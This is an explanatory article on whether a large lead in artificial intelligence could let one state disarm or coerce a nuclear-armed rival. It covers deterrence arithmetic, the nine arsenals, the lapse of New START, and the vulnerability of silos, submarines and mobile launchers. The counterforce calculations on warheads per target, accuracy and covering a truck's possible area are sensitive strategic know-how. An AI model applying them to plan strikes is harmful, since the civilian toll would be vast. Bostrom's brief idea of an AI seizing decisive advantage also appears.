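# Whether a decisive lead in AI lets one state coerce or disarm a nuclear-armed regime

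## How nuclear deterrence works and which states rely on it

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Nine states have such weapons. Strategists usually hold that a government able to retaliate is safe from foreign invasion and overthrow, because nothing the invader could win would be worth the cities it would lose. Rapid progress in artificial intelligence (AI) has cast some doubt on that view. A state far ahead in AI (the leading state) might find a way to stop a nuclear-armed rival (the lagging state) from being able to retaliate, and could then dictate terms to it. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, discussed this possibility in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and runs a podcast. They argue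 that as long as deterrence holds, even a very large advantage in AI will not let one state fully dominate a nuclear-armed rival.

### Retaliation and survivability

Deterrence works on the attacker's calculation. In rough form, an attacker holds back when

G < p × D

where G is what it would gain by attacking, D is the damage that retaliation would do, and p is the chance that the retaliation arrives. Leaders do not really multiply these things out, and they have to believe the threat in the first place. Still, the formula is useful for seeing where a technologically superior attacker would push. Strategists call the level of expected retaliation at which an attacker decides not to attack "unacceptable damage", and they disagree about how many warheads it takes. Since even a few nuclear explosions would be a catastrophe, the attacker's best hope is to drive p close to zero.

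Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to absorb an attack and still retaliate with a devastating nuclear strike. Some weapons have to survive, someone has to be able to order their use, and the warheads have to get past any defences. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of systems that warn of attack and carry launch orders, including satellites that detect missile launches and radio links to submarines. Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that an attacker could undermine a second strike by destroying the arsenal, disabling NC3, or building missile defences good enough to stop the retaliatory strike.

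This is why survivability matters more than the number of warheads. Imagine a state with 400 warheads in fixed positions, each of which an attacker can destroy with 98 percent reliability. It can expect to have 8 left. A state with only 40 warheads, all of them on one submarine that nobody can find, keeps all 40. Britain's position is close to the second case: it owns about 225 warheads, but the 40 or so on the one boat at sea do most of the deterring on an ordinary day. (It also follows that if somebody does find the boat, Britain's position changes overnight.)

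### What protects each kind of launcher

A silo is a reinforced underground shaft that holds an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). Only a very close hit will destroy the missile, but the silo cannot move and rivals know where it is. Silos are therefore the obvious target for counterforce, which means attacks on an opponent's nuclear forces rather than its cities, such as a salvo aimed at the 400 American missile silos. Missiles that carry several independently aimed warheads make such an attack more efficient, since one of them can destroy missiles in up to ten silos. Kristensen and Korda (2026) point out in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, that this puts leaders under pressure in a crisis to fire their own missiles before they lose them.

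One answer is launch on warning, which means retaliating once sensors detect an attack but before its warheads land. China appears to be building the means to do this. The US Defense Department estimates that Chinese satellites can detect an ICBM within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre in three to four minutes, after which ground radars can probably confirm it. An ICBM takes roughly half an hour to travel between continents, so the leadership would have some minutes to decide. The danger is a false alarm, which the United States and Russia try to guard against by requiring two independent kinds of sensor to detect an attack before anyone authorises a launch.

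Having many silos also helps protect missiles from attack. China has about 320 silos for one missile type, the DF-31B, and the Pentagon estimated in 2025 that more than 100 of the silos in China's three new fields held missiles. An attacker that could not tell which silos were full would have to aim at all of them.

Russia and China also mount missiles on large trucks. These road-mobile launchers survive by moving and by hiding under netting and bridges and in tunnels. The trucks are fragile, so they are safe only while the attacker does not know where they are. The United States has none because, according to Winter-Levy, Americans would not tolerate nuclear missiles on the highway.

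Most experts regard a submarine on patrol as the most survivable launcher. The ocean is enormous, seawater blocks radar, and the boats are so quiet that nuclear submarines have occasionally collided with each other. Each boat can carry up to 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy, although Kristensen and Korda's figures put an ordinary American load at 80 to 100 (20 missiles with four or five warheads each). But a boat in port is an easy target, and a small fleet struggles to keep even one at sea. British patrols lasted 60 to 70 days in the 1970s and have reportedly stretched to between 150 and 200 days because of delays in refitting the other boats.

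Bombers are the most exposed because they stand at a handful of airfields and need warning to take off or scatter. Unlike missiles, though, they can be recalled after launch. In 2025 Ukrainian drones damaged several of Russia's strategic bombers, and the fleet shrank from around 67 to about 60. The United States and Russia keep a full "triad" of land-based missiles, submarines and bombers so that a breakthrough against one leaves the others intact.

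States also differ in how ready they keep these weapons. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads are mounted on ballistic missiles and kept on high alert. Nearly all of them are American or Russian, and the rest are French or British. Pakistan stores its warheads apart from the launchers, and Israel probably does too. China and India mostly do the same, though both may have begun sending a few warheads to sea. Separate storage lowers the risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch, but it allows an enemy to target the depots in a surprise peacetime attack. A government that expects a crisis also has to move its warheads to the launchers in time, possibly while its enemy is watching.

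### The nine arsenals

The table gives Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026. "Stockpile" covers the warheads available for military use. "Deployed" warheads are on missiles or at bases with operational forces. A limited arsenal has tens to a few hundred warheads.

| State | Stockpile | Deployed | Launchers other than submarines | Submarines and patrols | Limited arsenal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
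| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 | 324 ICBMs, in silos and on trucks; 60 bombers; many short-range systems | 13 boats, about 2 in refit | No |
| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 | 400 ICBMs in silos; 65 bombers; fighter aircraft | 14 boats, 2 in long-term maintenance and usually 1–2 more in shorter maintenance | No |
| China | 620 | about 34 | 775 land-based launchers, in silos and on trucks, some with conventional missions; 20 bombers | 6 boats, near-continuous patrols | Between |
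| France | 290 | 280 | 50 aircraft with cruise missiles | 4 boats, 1 in overhaul | Yes |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 120 | None | 4 boats, 1 always at sea | Yes |
| India | 190 | about 12 | 88 land-based launchers; 48 aircraft | 3 boats, occasional patrols by one | Yes |
| Pakistan | 170 | 0 | 126 land-based launchers; 36 aircraft | None; a sea-launched cruise missile is in development | Yes |
| Israel | 90 | 0 | 50 land-based missiles; about 50 aircraft | 5 diesel-electric boats, possibly with nuclear cruise missiles | Yes |
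| North Korea | about 60 | 0 | Land-based missiles of all ranges, numbers uncertain | None operational | Yes |

Refits and maintenance limit how many American, Russian and French submarines can be at sea. China is hard to classify. Its stockpile is more than twice the size of Britain's or France's and still growing, but it is a fraction of the size of the American or Russian one, and most of it is in storage.

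The stockpiles total 9,745 warheads, and the United States and Russia own 83 percent of them. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a running count that the Federation of American Scientists has since updated to 2026, gives the same total, but it is not an independent check because the same researchers produced both counts. The reliability of the figures varies by country. The American estimate has a solid basis because Washington declassified the size of its stockpile in 2024 (3,748 warheads as of September 2023). Most of the other governments publish almost nothing. Even for Russia, the head of US Strategic Command gave a figure of about 4,600 in March 2026, some 200 more than the researchers' estimate. North Korea may have enough fissile material for at least 90 warheads, and the figure of 60 is an estimate of how many it has assembled.

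### The end of New START

New START capped the two largest nuclear arsenals, those of the United States and Russia, until February 2026. The treaty, signed in 2010 and extended in 2021, allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and provided for inspections, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát*, which cites a report by the Russian broadcaster RT. (Both countries' deployed totals in the table are above the cap, mainly because the researchers count all the weapons at bomber bases.) The treaty then lapsed without a replacement. In the podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked.

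Those six months are over. In late September the Kremlin was still waiting for negotiations on a replacement to begin, according to DeCamp (2026), in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*. Russia says the United States never answered its offer to keep the warhead caps for another year. The Trump administration wants any new agreement to include China, and the Kremlin wants the talks to cover the British and French arsenals. In November the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to Blinova (2026), in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik, but that is far from agreeing on a limit.

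Both countries are now free to put more warheads on the missiles they already have. Each American ICBM carries one warhead, but half of them could carry up to three, and the extra warheads are in storage. Loading them would raise the deployed total fairly quickly but do very little for survivability, because a silo with three warheads is no harder to destroy than a silo with one and is a more tempting target. The treaty's expiry also ended any prospect of reviving its data exchanges. Kristensen and colleagues note that the two governments had already stopped publishing the data in 2023.

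### What a deterrent is supposed to prevent

A disarming strike is a counterforce attack meant to leave the victim unable to retaliate effectively. If it destroys all of the victim's nuclear weapons, strategists call it a "splendid first strike". Against Britain, that would mean sinking the submarine on patrol and hitting the rest of the fleet in port at almost the same time. A state that could carry out a disarming strike and escape unacceptable retaliation has nuclear primacy. Primacy is relative to a particular opponent. A state able to destroy or shoot down all of North Korea's warheads would have primacy over North Korea, but might be nowhere near having it over Russia.

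A state with a decisive lead in AI might never need to attack, because the threat could be enough. Compellence is the use of threats to make a state do something or give something up, whereas deterrence only aims to stop it from acting. For example, "Do not invade the South or we will bomb you" is deterrence, while "Hand over your warheads or we will bomb you" is compellence.

The immunity claim is that a regime with a secure second strike cannot be overthrown or disarmed from outside. An attacker may have enough troops and aircraft to do it, but according to the claim, no sane government would accept the nuclear retaliation. The claim does not cover coups and revolutions, against which nuclear missiles are little use. It depends mostly on the second strike being secure, because nuclear forces that an attacker can find, cut off from their orders or shoot down give no immunity.

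So the claim covers invasion, forced disarmament and regime change imposed by a foreign power. Winter-Levy described nuclear deterrence to 80,000 Hours as an upper bound on coercion. He said the American economy is something like 15 times the size of Russia's, but the United States can push Russia only so far, because Russia can always raise the risk of nuclear war over matters such as territory or the survival of its regime. Contests between nuclear powers then depend less on which state is stronger than on which cares more and will take the greater risk.

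Other states can still do a good deal to a nuclear-armed state below that bound. Western sanctions appear to be helping to slow the modernisation of Russia's nuclear forces. Espionage also continues, and it is part of how the Pentagon knows about Chinese silos. Limited fighting is possible too. In May 2025 India struck Pakistani air and missile bases with conventional weapons, and Kristensen and Korda report that analysts believe some of those bases have nuclear missions. Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), describes the strikes without qualification as an attack on infrastructure related to nuclear weapons. Pakistan did not reply with a nuclear strike, and both governments deliberately acted to keep the conflict conventional. Russia did not use nuclear weapons over the bombers it lost either. These cases show that a nuclear-armed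 state can be attacked, but they are consistent with the immunity claim, because India was not trying to disarm Pakistan or topple its government, and Ukraine has no means of doing either to Russia.

It is less clear that all nine states meet the claim's condition. Those that always have submarines on patrol have the strongest case. Pakistan keeps its warheads in storage on land. North Korea has no operational missile submarine, and there is no public evidence that it has a working warhead for its ICBMs. Its deterrent against the United States may therefore rest largely on the threat its shorter-range missiles pose to South Korea and Japan. Such a regime's immunity depends on how many of its launchers an attacker could find.

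## What counts as a decisive AI lead, and the argument that it defeats deterrence

AI might help an attacker find more launchers or shoot down more missiles. How much it helps depends on how far ahead the attacker is and for how long. A decisive AI lead is one large enough, and held long enough, for the leading state to field capabilities that the lagging state cannot match or offset in time. The lagging state does not need the same technology to offset a capability. If the leading state builds sensors that can spot missile trucks, a few hundred convincing dummy trucks may be enough to offset them.

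### Models, factories and weapons

People often conflate three kinds of AI lead. A state may have better AI models. It may do military research faster and build weapons more cheaply, because the models do the work of engineers and run the factories. Or it may have weapons in service that its rival cannot counter. Only weapons in service can stop a retaliatory strike. Suppose a model can pick out a submarine's engine noise better than any naval analyst and also designs a cheap underwater sensor that a factory can make by the thousand. Britain's nuclear-armed submarine on patrol is still safe until somebody has put the sensors in the sea, connected them to weapons and tested the whole system.

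A lead in AI research can shrink before it reaches military use. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. Sceptics also point out that even brilliant ideas still have to go through procurement and production. Whether a lead is decisive depends on its size, not simply on who first reaches superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. Delaney argues in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that getting there a week before a rival would not bring supremacy.

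In a few areas, a new military capability requires almost nothing but new software. Hacking tools don't need a factory, and neither do programs that search satellite images a state already collects. A lead in AI models could become a military capability much faster in these areas, possibly without the rival noticing.

### From Bostrom to Aschenbrenner

Writers on AI more often use the term "decisive strategic advantage". According to Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined it in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom meant a lead, in technology and other respects, big enough for its holder to dominate the world and set up a permanent world government.

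That is a much higher bar than a decisive AI lead. The entry *Decisive strategic advantage* on the EA Forum, a discussion site, points out that domination may take more than the power to destroy, since the dominant party might also have to be safe from attack. A state could have a decisive AI lead over North Korea and be able to disarm it, even though Russia could still destroy the leading state's cities.

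Bostrom distinguished between having a decisive advantage and being willing to use it. His example was the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949, which the United States did not use to take over the world. People are wary of staking everything they have on an even bet, and Bostrom suspected that an AI might not be, as Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* explains. But if the AI belongs to a state with a human government, that wariness still matters. Pimpale therefore includes willingness in the definition, reasoning that an advantage nobody would use is hardly decisive. It is also debatable whether the American monopoly was decisive. One reader objected that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany, so losing a few cities would not have crippled it. The objection appears in the comments on *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace,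 2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book.

Ten years after Bostrom's book, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the idea to states and their nuclear weapons in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He starts from the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition whose technology was 20 to 30 years ahead destroyed Iraq's army, the fourth-largest in the world, in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner argues that a country could make decades of military progress in a few years if AI systems did the research, so a lead of one to three years might give it as large an advantage as the coalition had. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the comparison cannot show that such a lead would work against a nuclear-armed state.

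Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would probably let a state destroy a rival's nuclear forces pre-emptively. In his account, better sensors would locate mobile launchers and even the quietest submarines, millions or billions of mouse-sized drones would cross the border undetected and sabotage the weapons, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He considers it plausible that a lead of a few months would be enough, partly because superhuman hacking might shut down an opponent's armed forces. He sketches these as possibilities and gives no detection ranges, costs or construction times.

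Aschenbrenner also expects the winner to suffer no significant casualties. Delaney calls an advantage "decisive" if its holder is almost certain to achieve its aims and "overwhelming" if it can do so with negligible losses. If the United States destroyed all but three of Russia's warheads and then lost three cities, it might have won decisively, but few Americans would call those losses negligible. A decisive advantage over a nuclear-armed opponent may therefore not be worth using unless it is also overwhelming.

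### The argument in five premises

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call this family of views the "dominance doctrine" and describe it in three steps: automated AI research produces a lead that nobody can close, the lead gives its holder a decisive strategic advantage, and the holder uses that advantage to neutralise its opponents. When the opponents have nuclear weapons, it helps to divide the argument further, because the leading government must be confident enough to risk acting and must then achieve its aim.

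1. One state gains a large lead in AI. The usual story is that AI systems take over AI research, progress speeds up, and whoever got there first pulls further and further ahead. Good evidence would include how much AI really accelerates AI research, whether the gap between the best American and Chinese models is widening, and how easily a rival can steal a model. Expert opinion is weaker evidence, but there is some. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts. More than half of the participants thought there was at least an even chance of technological progress becoming over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

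2. That state turns its lead into fielded capability before the other side adapts. This depends on how long armed forces take to buy, test and deploy new equipment, and how much of that time AI can save. It also depends on how quickly nuclear-armed states have reacted to new threats in the past, and on how much of the work they could see from outside.

3. The new capability cuts expected retaliation below what the leading state will accept. In terms of the rough formula for deterrence, p × D falls below G. Engineering supplies part of the evidence, such as how far away a sensor can detect a submarine and how often interceptors hit their targets in tests. The rest is a political judgement about what counts as unacceptable damage.

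4. The leading state's government believes this with enough confidence to attack or make threats. Since nobody can rehearse a disarming strike on the real target, the best evidence is probably what leaders did in the past when they had a chance to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons or the factories that made them.

5. The threat or strike then achieves the political aim. The relevant evidence is the record of coercive threats, and of wars that the technologically superior side lost. A lot depends on the aim. Aschenbrenner wants the United States, once it is clearly winning, to offer China a deal in which China accepts limits on dangerous technology and receives a share of the benefits and a guarantee of noninterference. Such a deal would leave the Chinese regime in power, so Beijing might accept it well before it would accept disarmament or overthrow.

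Threats and strikes place different demands on the leading state. Pimpale distinguishes capabilities that still work after everyone knows about them from those that work only in secret. A government can show off a missile shield and then make demands. But if it reveals that it can track its rival's submarines, the rival may change its patrols or its boats. A secret capability is therefore of little use for compellence, and the government may have to choose between using it and keeping quiet about it.

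Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reduce the military part of the argument to two conditions. The first is an extremely rapid or discontinuous leap in military capability. If capabilities improved gradually, other states would build their own AI and keep rough parity, as they might if AI spread through economies like the technologies of the Industrial Revolution. They would also have time to sabotage the leader's project. Gradual improvement could still be decisive if one state continued alone and unimpeded, but Katzke and Futerman think this is unlikely. The second condition is that the technology undermines nuclear deterrents, so that a nuclear power can no longer credibly threaten to retaliate.

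Katzke and Futerman take both conditions from people who want the United States to race for superintelligence, without trying to show that either will hold. They argue that if those people are right, the race itself could start a war. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, had already made a similar point about speed in Katja Grace's reading group. He agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes could give someone a decisive advantage, especially if the changes took the world by surprise, but without such changes he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

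### Why Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect deterrence to hold

Lalwani and Winter-Levy made the opposing case in "The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?" (*Foreign Affairs*, 2025) and repeated it in an interview with 80,000 Hours. (Mutual assured destruction means that two rivals each have a second-strike capability against the other.) They doubt that AI will soon deliver any of the three ways of defeating a second strike. To destroy the arsenal, an attacker has to find every missile-carrying submarine and truck at the same moment, and better software does not make the sea more transparent. Missile defences take years to build, and rivals would spend those years working out how to get past them. Command networks have backups that run on different frequencies and software, and an attacker cannot test its malware on the actual networks.

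The attacker needs to be nearly certain of success against everything at once, so the defender only needs to keep that success uncertain. According to Winter-Levy, many ways of doing this are cheap and crude. A country can build decoys or drive its launchers faster without the world's best AI. The political scientist James Fearon, whose argument Rendall and colleagues summarise, also thinks even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome some countermeasures. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* reports that Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, goes further and suggests AI may help the side that is hiding, by acting as a "fog of war machine" that makes military deception more effective. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, is less confident that the defender can keep up.

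Lalwani and Winter-Levy also doubt that a government would act on such a capability if it had one. Lalwani asked the 80,000 Hours audience to imagine telling the president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president might not believe it, and if he did, he would still have to launch hundreds or perhaps thousands of nuclear weapons, relying on a system that nobody could fully test. Winter-Levy added that leaders have a clear idea of what nuclear war looks like but only a vague one of what losing an AI race would mean.

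Much of this depends on the lagging state having time to react, as both of them say. Winter-Levy thinks the critical question is whether AI progress turns into a military advantage faster than threatened states can adapt. Suppose that, after a breakthrough, the leading state needs F months to field a new capability and the lagging state needs A months to notice and put a countermeasure in place. If F is smaller than A, the lagging state is vulnerable for A − F months.

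As an invented example, suppose a state needs 36 months to build a network of sensors across an ocean. After 12 months, its rival sees the ships laying the sensors. The rival needs another 18 months to respond, so it is ready before the network is finished and is never exposed. Now suppose the breakthrough is a better program for analysing intelligence, which takes 3 months to install and which the rival doesn't discover for a year. If the rival again needs 18 months to respond, it is exposed for 27 months. Winter-Levy made the same distinction without numbers, arguing that other states would see sensors and missile defences going up but might not know that an enemy had become much better at reading the data it already had.

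Lalwani said that if AI went from below human level to far above it within weeks or months, this "could really change the calculus" on nuclear deterrence. Winter-Levy expects that some things would slow the leading state even then, since armed forces have to test a system and rewrite their doctrine before they rely on it, and leaders worry about legitimacy. That seems right, but the lagging state has a bureaucracy too, and it stays vulnerable for longer if its officials spend months arguing about whether the threat is real. So the two sides disagree less about whether a very sudden lead would be dangerous than about how likely one is.

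### Outgrowing a rival instead of disarming it

In a second argument, the leading state coerces its rival without disabling the rival's missiles. It uses AI to grow so much faster that the rival falls too far behind to catch up, and then maintains the pressure until the rival gives in. Aschenbrenner considers growth rates in the tens of percent a year plausible. Over ten years, an economy growing 30 percent a year becomes about 14 times as large, while one growing 3 percent a year becomes about a third larger. If the two started at the same size, the faster-growing one would end up roughly ten times as large as the other. The leading state could then build far more weapons, buy off its rival's allies and, as Delaney notes, use its lead to interfere with the rival's own AI development.

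The leading state could also win wars on other countries' territory. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, point out that nuclear powers do not normally use or threaten to use nuclear weapons in proxy wars, so the side with the better conventional forces can usually expect to win. For instance, the United States could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. They conclude that if deterrence holds, a country that lost the AI race would lose much of its power abroad but could still defend its own territory.

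The argument for outgrowing a rival has to go beyond that. It works only if the lagging regime would surrender something it values as much as its own survival, under pressure that never gives it a good enough reason to use its weapons. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that new technologies might offer ways around nuclear weapons, but he doubts that wealth alone will. He said the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic power but still have little success in making it do things it does not want to do.

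## Finding and destroying missiles and submarines

An attacker that wants to disarm a nuclear-armed rival by force has to destroy almost every launcher before it fires. A 95 percent chance of destroying any one launcher sounds good, but against 100 launchers it almost guarantees that some survive. If the attacker destroys each of n launchers with probability p, and each attempt succeeds or fails independently, it destroys all of them with probability

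pⁿ

If an attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each launcher, independently of the others, its chance of destroying all 100 launchers in an arsenal is about 0.6 percent (0.95^100). That rises to about 90 percent if the chance for each launcher is 99.9 percent (0.999^100). The table shows the chance of destroying every launcher in arsenals of other sizes.

| Launchers | 95% success against each | 99% success against each | 99.9% success against each |
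|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 99% |
| 30 | 21% | 74% | 97% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 90% |
| 400 | practically 0 | 2% | 67% |

Small arsenals are much more exposed than large ones. An attacker with a 95 percent chance of destroying each launcher has a better than even chance of destroying all of them if there are 10, but should expect about 5 to survive if there are 100.

The formula assumes that each failure is independent. Real failures are often linked, since a faulty type of fuse or a mistaken intelligence estimate could spare dozens of launchers at once. For the same average success rate, linked failures make it more likely than the table implies that an attack destroys every launcher, but they also mean that more launchers survive when it doesn't. In the extreme case, a plan with a 95 percent average success rate has a 95 percent chance of destroying all 100 launchers and a 5 percent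 chance of destroying none.

### Silos

An attacker already knows where the silos are, so the hard part is landing close enough. Engineers describe a missile's accuracy by its circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle around the target inside which half of the warheads land. If a warhead destroys the silo whenever it lands within a distance R, its chance of doing so is roughly

1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²)

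The chance is 50 percent when R equals the CEP and 94 percent when R is twice the CEP. The defender can shrink R by adding concrete and steel. Leitenberg (2026) gives the example of a Soviet silo built to withstand a blast pressure of 300 pounds per square inch. An American missile of moderate accuracy and power might well destroy it, but probably not if the Soviets hardened it to 2,000 pounds. Near the explosion, blast pressure falls roughly with the cube of the distance, so this hardening cuts R by nearly half and, in the formula, lowers a 94 percent chance to about 54 percent.

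Better guidance can more than make up for this, because by the same cube rule, halving the CEP helps as much as making the bomb eight times more powerful. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), Lieber and Press argue that technological advances are making it harder for states to protect and hide their arsenals, and they want the United States to improve its counterforce weapons further. They had already made the case about Russia in "The End of MAD?" (2006). A review on ISSF, an academic forum on international security, quotes their claim from that period that the United States could conceivably disarm Russia or China of its long-range nuclear weapons.

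Lieber and Press's 2006 plan for a US strike on Russia assumed that Russia was at a low state of alert. According to Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, the plan listed 799 targets, including silos, airfields and garrisons for mobile launchers, and required 2,890 warheads. Pimpale adds that Lieber and Press made several optimistic assumptions. The United States now deploys only 1,770 warheads. It would have to load more than a thousand others before carrying out the same plan, and Russia would have a good chance of noticing.

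A plan like this needs several warheads for each silo because some missiles fail on the way. If one missile in ten fails and the rest always destroy their targets, two warheads from different missiles have a 99 percent chance of destroying a silo, and three have a 99.9 percent chance. Aiming three at each of China's 320 or so silos would take 960 warheads, more than half of those the United States deploys, and would still leave about a one in four chance that at least one silo survived. *America's Strategic Deterrent*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, argues similarly that the United States should keep its silos because an enemy would have to use a nearly prohibitive share of its best warheads against them. Digging more silos also increases the number of warheads an attacker needs. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the growth of China's arsenal is quickly eroding America's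 prospects of winning a nuclear war, if winning one is possible at all.

The enemy may also launch a missile before the warhead aimed at it lands. Pimpale suggests firing missiles from submarines near the enemy's coast on low, fast trajectories. These could reach targets 2,000 to 3,000 km away in about ten minutes, whereas he thinks leaders would need at least 15 minutes to assess the attack and order a response. But eight submarines with 80 to 100 warheads each carry only 640 to 800. Much of the attack would have to come from ICBMs, which would land about 20 minutes later if launched at the same moment. Any enemy missile that survived the first wave could be launched before the ICBMs arrived.

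More accurate missiles could also make an attack less deadly to civilians. A warhead has to explode at ground level to destroy a hard silo, and the explosion throws up radioactive debris. Pimpale cites a 1986 study that simulated half-megaton explosions on all the American silo fields. It estimated that the blasts would kill 100,000 to 200,000 people and the fallout would kill 2.2 to 14.9 million. Lieber and Press say that highly accurate nuclear weapons would allow strikes with virtually no fallout. According to figures Pimpale takes from their work, a 5-kiloton warhead could destroy a hardened silo with a CEP of 50 metres, and a 0.3-kiloton warhead could do so with a CEP of 10 to 15 metres. Pimpale estimates that a strike with such small warheads would kill tens of thousands of people.

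Some shorter-range missiles already have a CEP of 50 metres, but no ICBM does. Pimpale thinks AI could make ICBMs that accurate fairly easily, because much of the work is in signal processing and the warhead's software. That is plausible, but a state would still have to test the warheads in flight, and other countries watch missile tests. Against silos, then, AI would mostly improve existing weapons.

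### Mobile launchers

An attacker's knowledge of where a missile truck is goes out of date within minutes. A truck that moves at speed v for a time t after the last sighting could be anywhere in a circle with area

A = π(vt)²

so doubling the time quadruples the area. Suppose a truck drives at 40 km/h and a 100-kiloton warhead destroys any truck within 3 km. These are round numbers for illustration, and the last column ignores the overlap between explosions, so it is a little too low.

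| Time from last sighting to explosion | Area the truck could be in | Warheads needed to cover it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 140 km² | 5 |
| 30 minutes | 1,260 km² | 44 |
| 60 minutes | 5,030 km² | 178 |

The truck can keep moving during an ICBM's half-hour flight, so an attacker that watched it until launch would still need about 44 warheads to be sure of destroying it, unless the warheads could change their aim in flight. Giving the missile a new target also takes time. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green 2015) cites a 1988 analysis of ways to retarget American ICBMs faster, which concluded that crews could retarget ten missiles in just under 12 minutes. That added delay would raise the number of warheads needed to about 87.

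Terrain can greatly reduce the number of warheads needed. The Soviet SS-25, a road-mobile ICBM, weighed more than 100 tons with its launcher and could use only certain roads. If the truck has to stay on a single road, after half an hour it is somewhere on a 40-kilometre stretch, which seven warheads would cover. Using tiny warheads to reduce civilian deaths increases the number needed. By the cube rule, a 0.3-kiloton warhead would destroy trucks only within about 430 metres, so covering the half-hour circle would take more than 2,000 of them. An attacker can therefore carry out a nearly fallout-free strike only against launchers whose positions it knows almost exactly.

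The attacker therefore needs to watch the trucks continuously. *Hide and Seek*, MacDonald's 2021 doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examines what it would take to do that with radar satellites, which can see through cloud and at night. MacDonald designed several constellations, ran many random simulations of how often they would detect the trucks, and worked out how an attacker would use warheads to cover the remaining uncertainty about where the trucks were. He tested this against a peer and a weaker adversary. A system that could track the trucks would need 50 or more satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars. He concluded that it probably wouldn't threaten the survival of mobile missiles, because countermeasures were cheap or already available.

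Pimpale is more optimistic about the satellites. Commercial radar satellites can already pick out moving trucks and pass over a given region about every 30 minutes. The United States plans to launch the first satellites of a continuous tracking system in 2028, and China is working on one too. Pimpale thinks countries could build such a constellation today without any lead in AI. (Half an hour between passes, plus half an hour of missile flight, puts the attacker in the last row of the table.)

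He largely agrees with MacDonald about the countermeasures, though. Crews can wait under cover while a satellite passes, but this stops working once there are so many satellites that one is always overhead. Mountains block radar that looks in from the side. Metal mesh over a road blocks radar the way the mesh in a microwave oven's door blocks microwaves, and opaque fabric on top hides the trucks from cameras. Jammers can drown out the radar signal, although they give away their own positions. The defender can also send out dummy trucks. With nine dummies for each real launcher, 100 launchers become 1,000 targets. Pimpale estimates that a defender could do most of this within a few months.

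The attacker could respond with lasers that detect exhaust gases leaking through the mesh. The defender would then have to seal and ventilate the tunnels or run the trucks on electricity, which is expensive. Pimpale argues that a launcher confined to such a network is no longer cheap or able to go anywhere. A more basic weakness of short tunnels is that an attacker could destroy them all without knowing where any of the trucks were. Pimpale imagines a few hundred miles of covered road on remote government land. If it were 300 miles (about 480 km) long and each warhead wrecked 6 km of it, 80 warheads would destroy the entire network. A defender with a small network would do better to combine it with dummies and a much larger area of ordinary roads.

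Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, doubted that a proposed American radar system could persistently track China's DF-31 missiles. But he did not think the missiles were sure to survive, because the United States had so many warheads.

Long and Green think Li's analysis is too narrow because it leaves out intercepted radio messages, stealthy drones and sensors on the ground. They studied declassified documents, official histories and officers' recollections to assess how well the United States had done against Soviet forces. A mobile ICBM travels with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker and guards, and the crews have to communicate with each other and with headquarters. Intercepting those communications for years can reveal which roads and launch sites the convoy uses. The Reagan administration ordered an urgent programme against mobile missiles in 1985. According to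 an official history, the goal was to be able to destroy at least 50 to 75 percent of them.

Even at the upper end of that goal, 25 of every 100 launchers would survive, far too many for a disarming strike. Long and Green say that most of the programme's work is still secret and that the public evidence of success is only suggestive. They take no position on whether an American first strike would ever have worked.

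Sceptics often point to the 1991 Gulf War, when coalition aircraft flew about 1,500 sorties against Iraq's mobile Scud missile launchers without a single confirmed kill. Long and Green consider this a poor comparison. The coalition had not mapped the launch sites beforehand, Scuds are less than half the weight of an SS-25, and aircraft with conventional bombs need a much more exact location than nuclear missiles do. Iraq also sent its orders by landline and courier, so the Americans had little to intercept. A nuclear-armed state that did the same would have trouble getting a launch order to its crews quickly. But it could do so for a few days in a crisis, and the attacker would lose one of its best sources of intelligence when it needed it.

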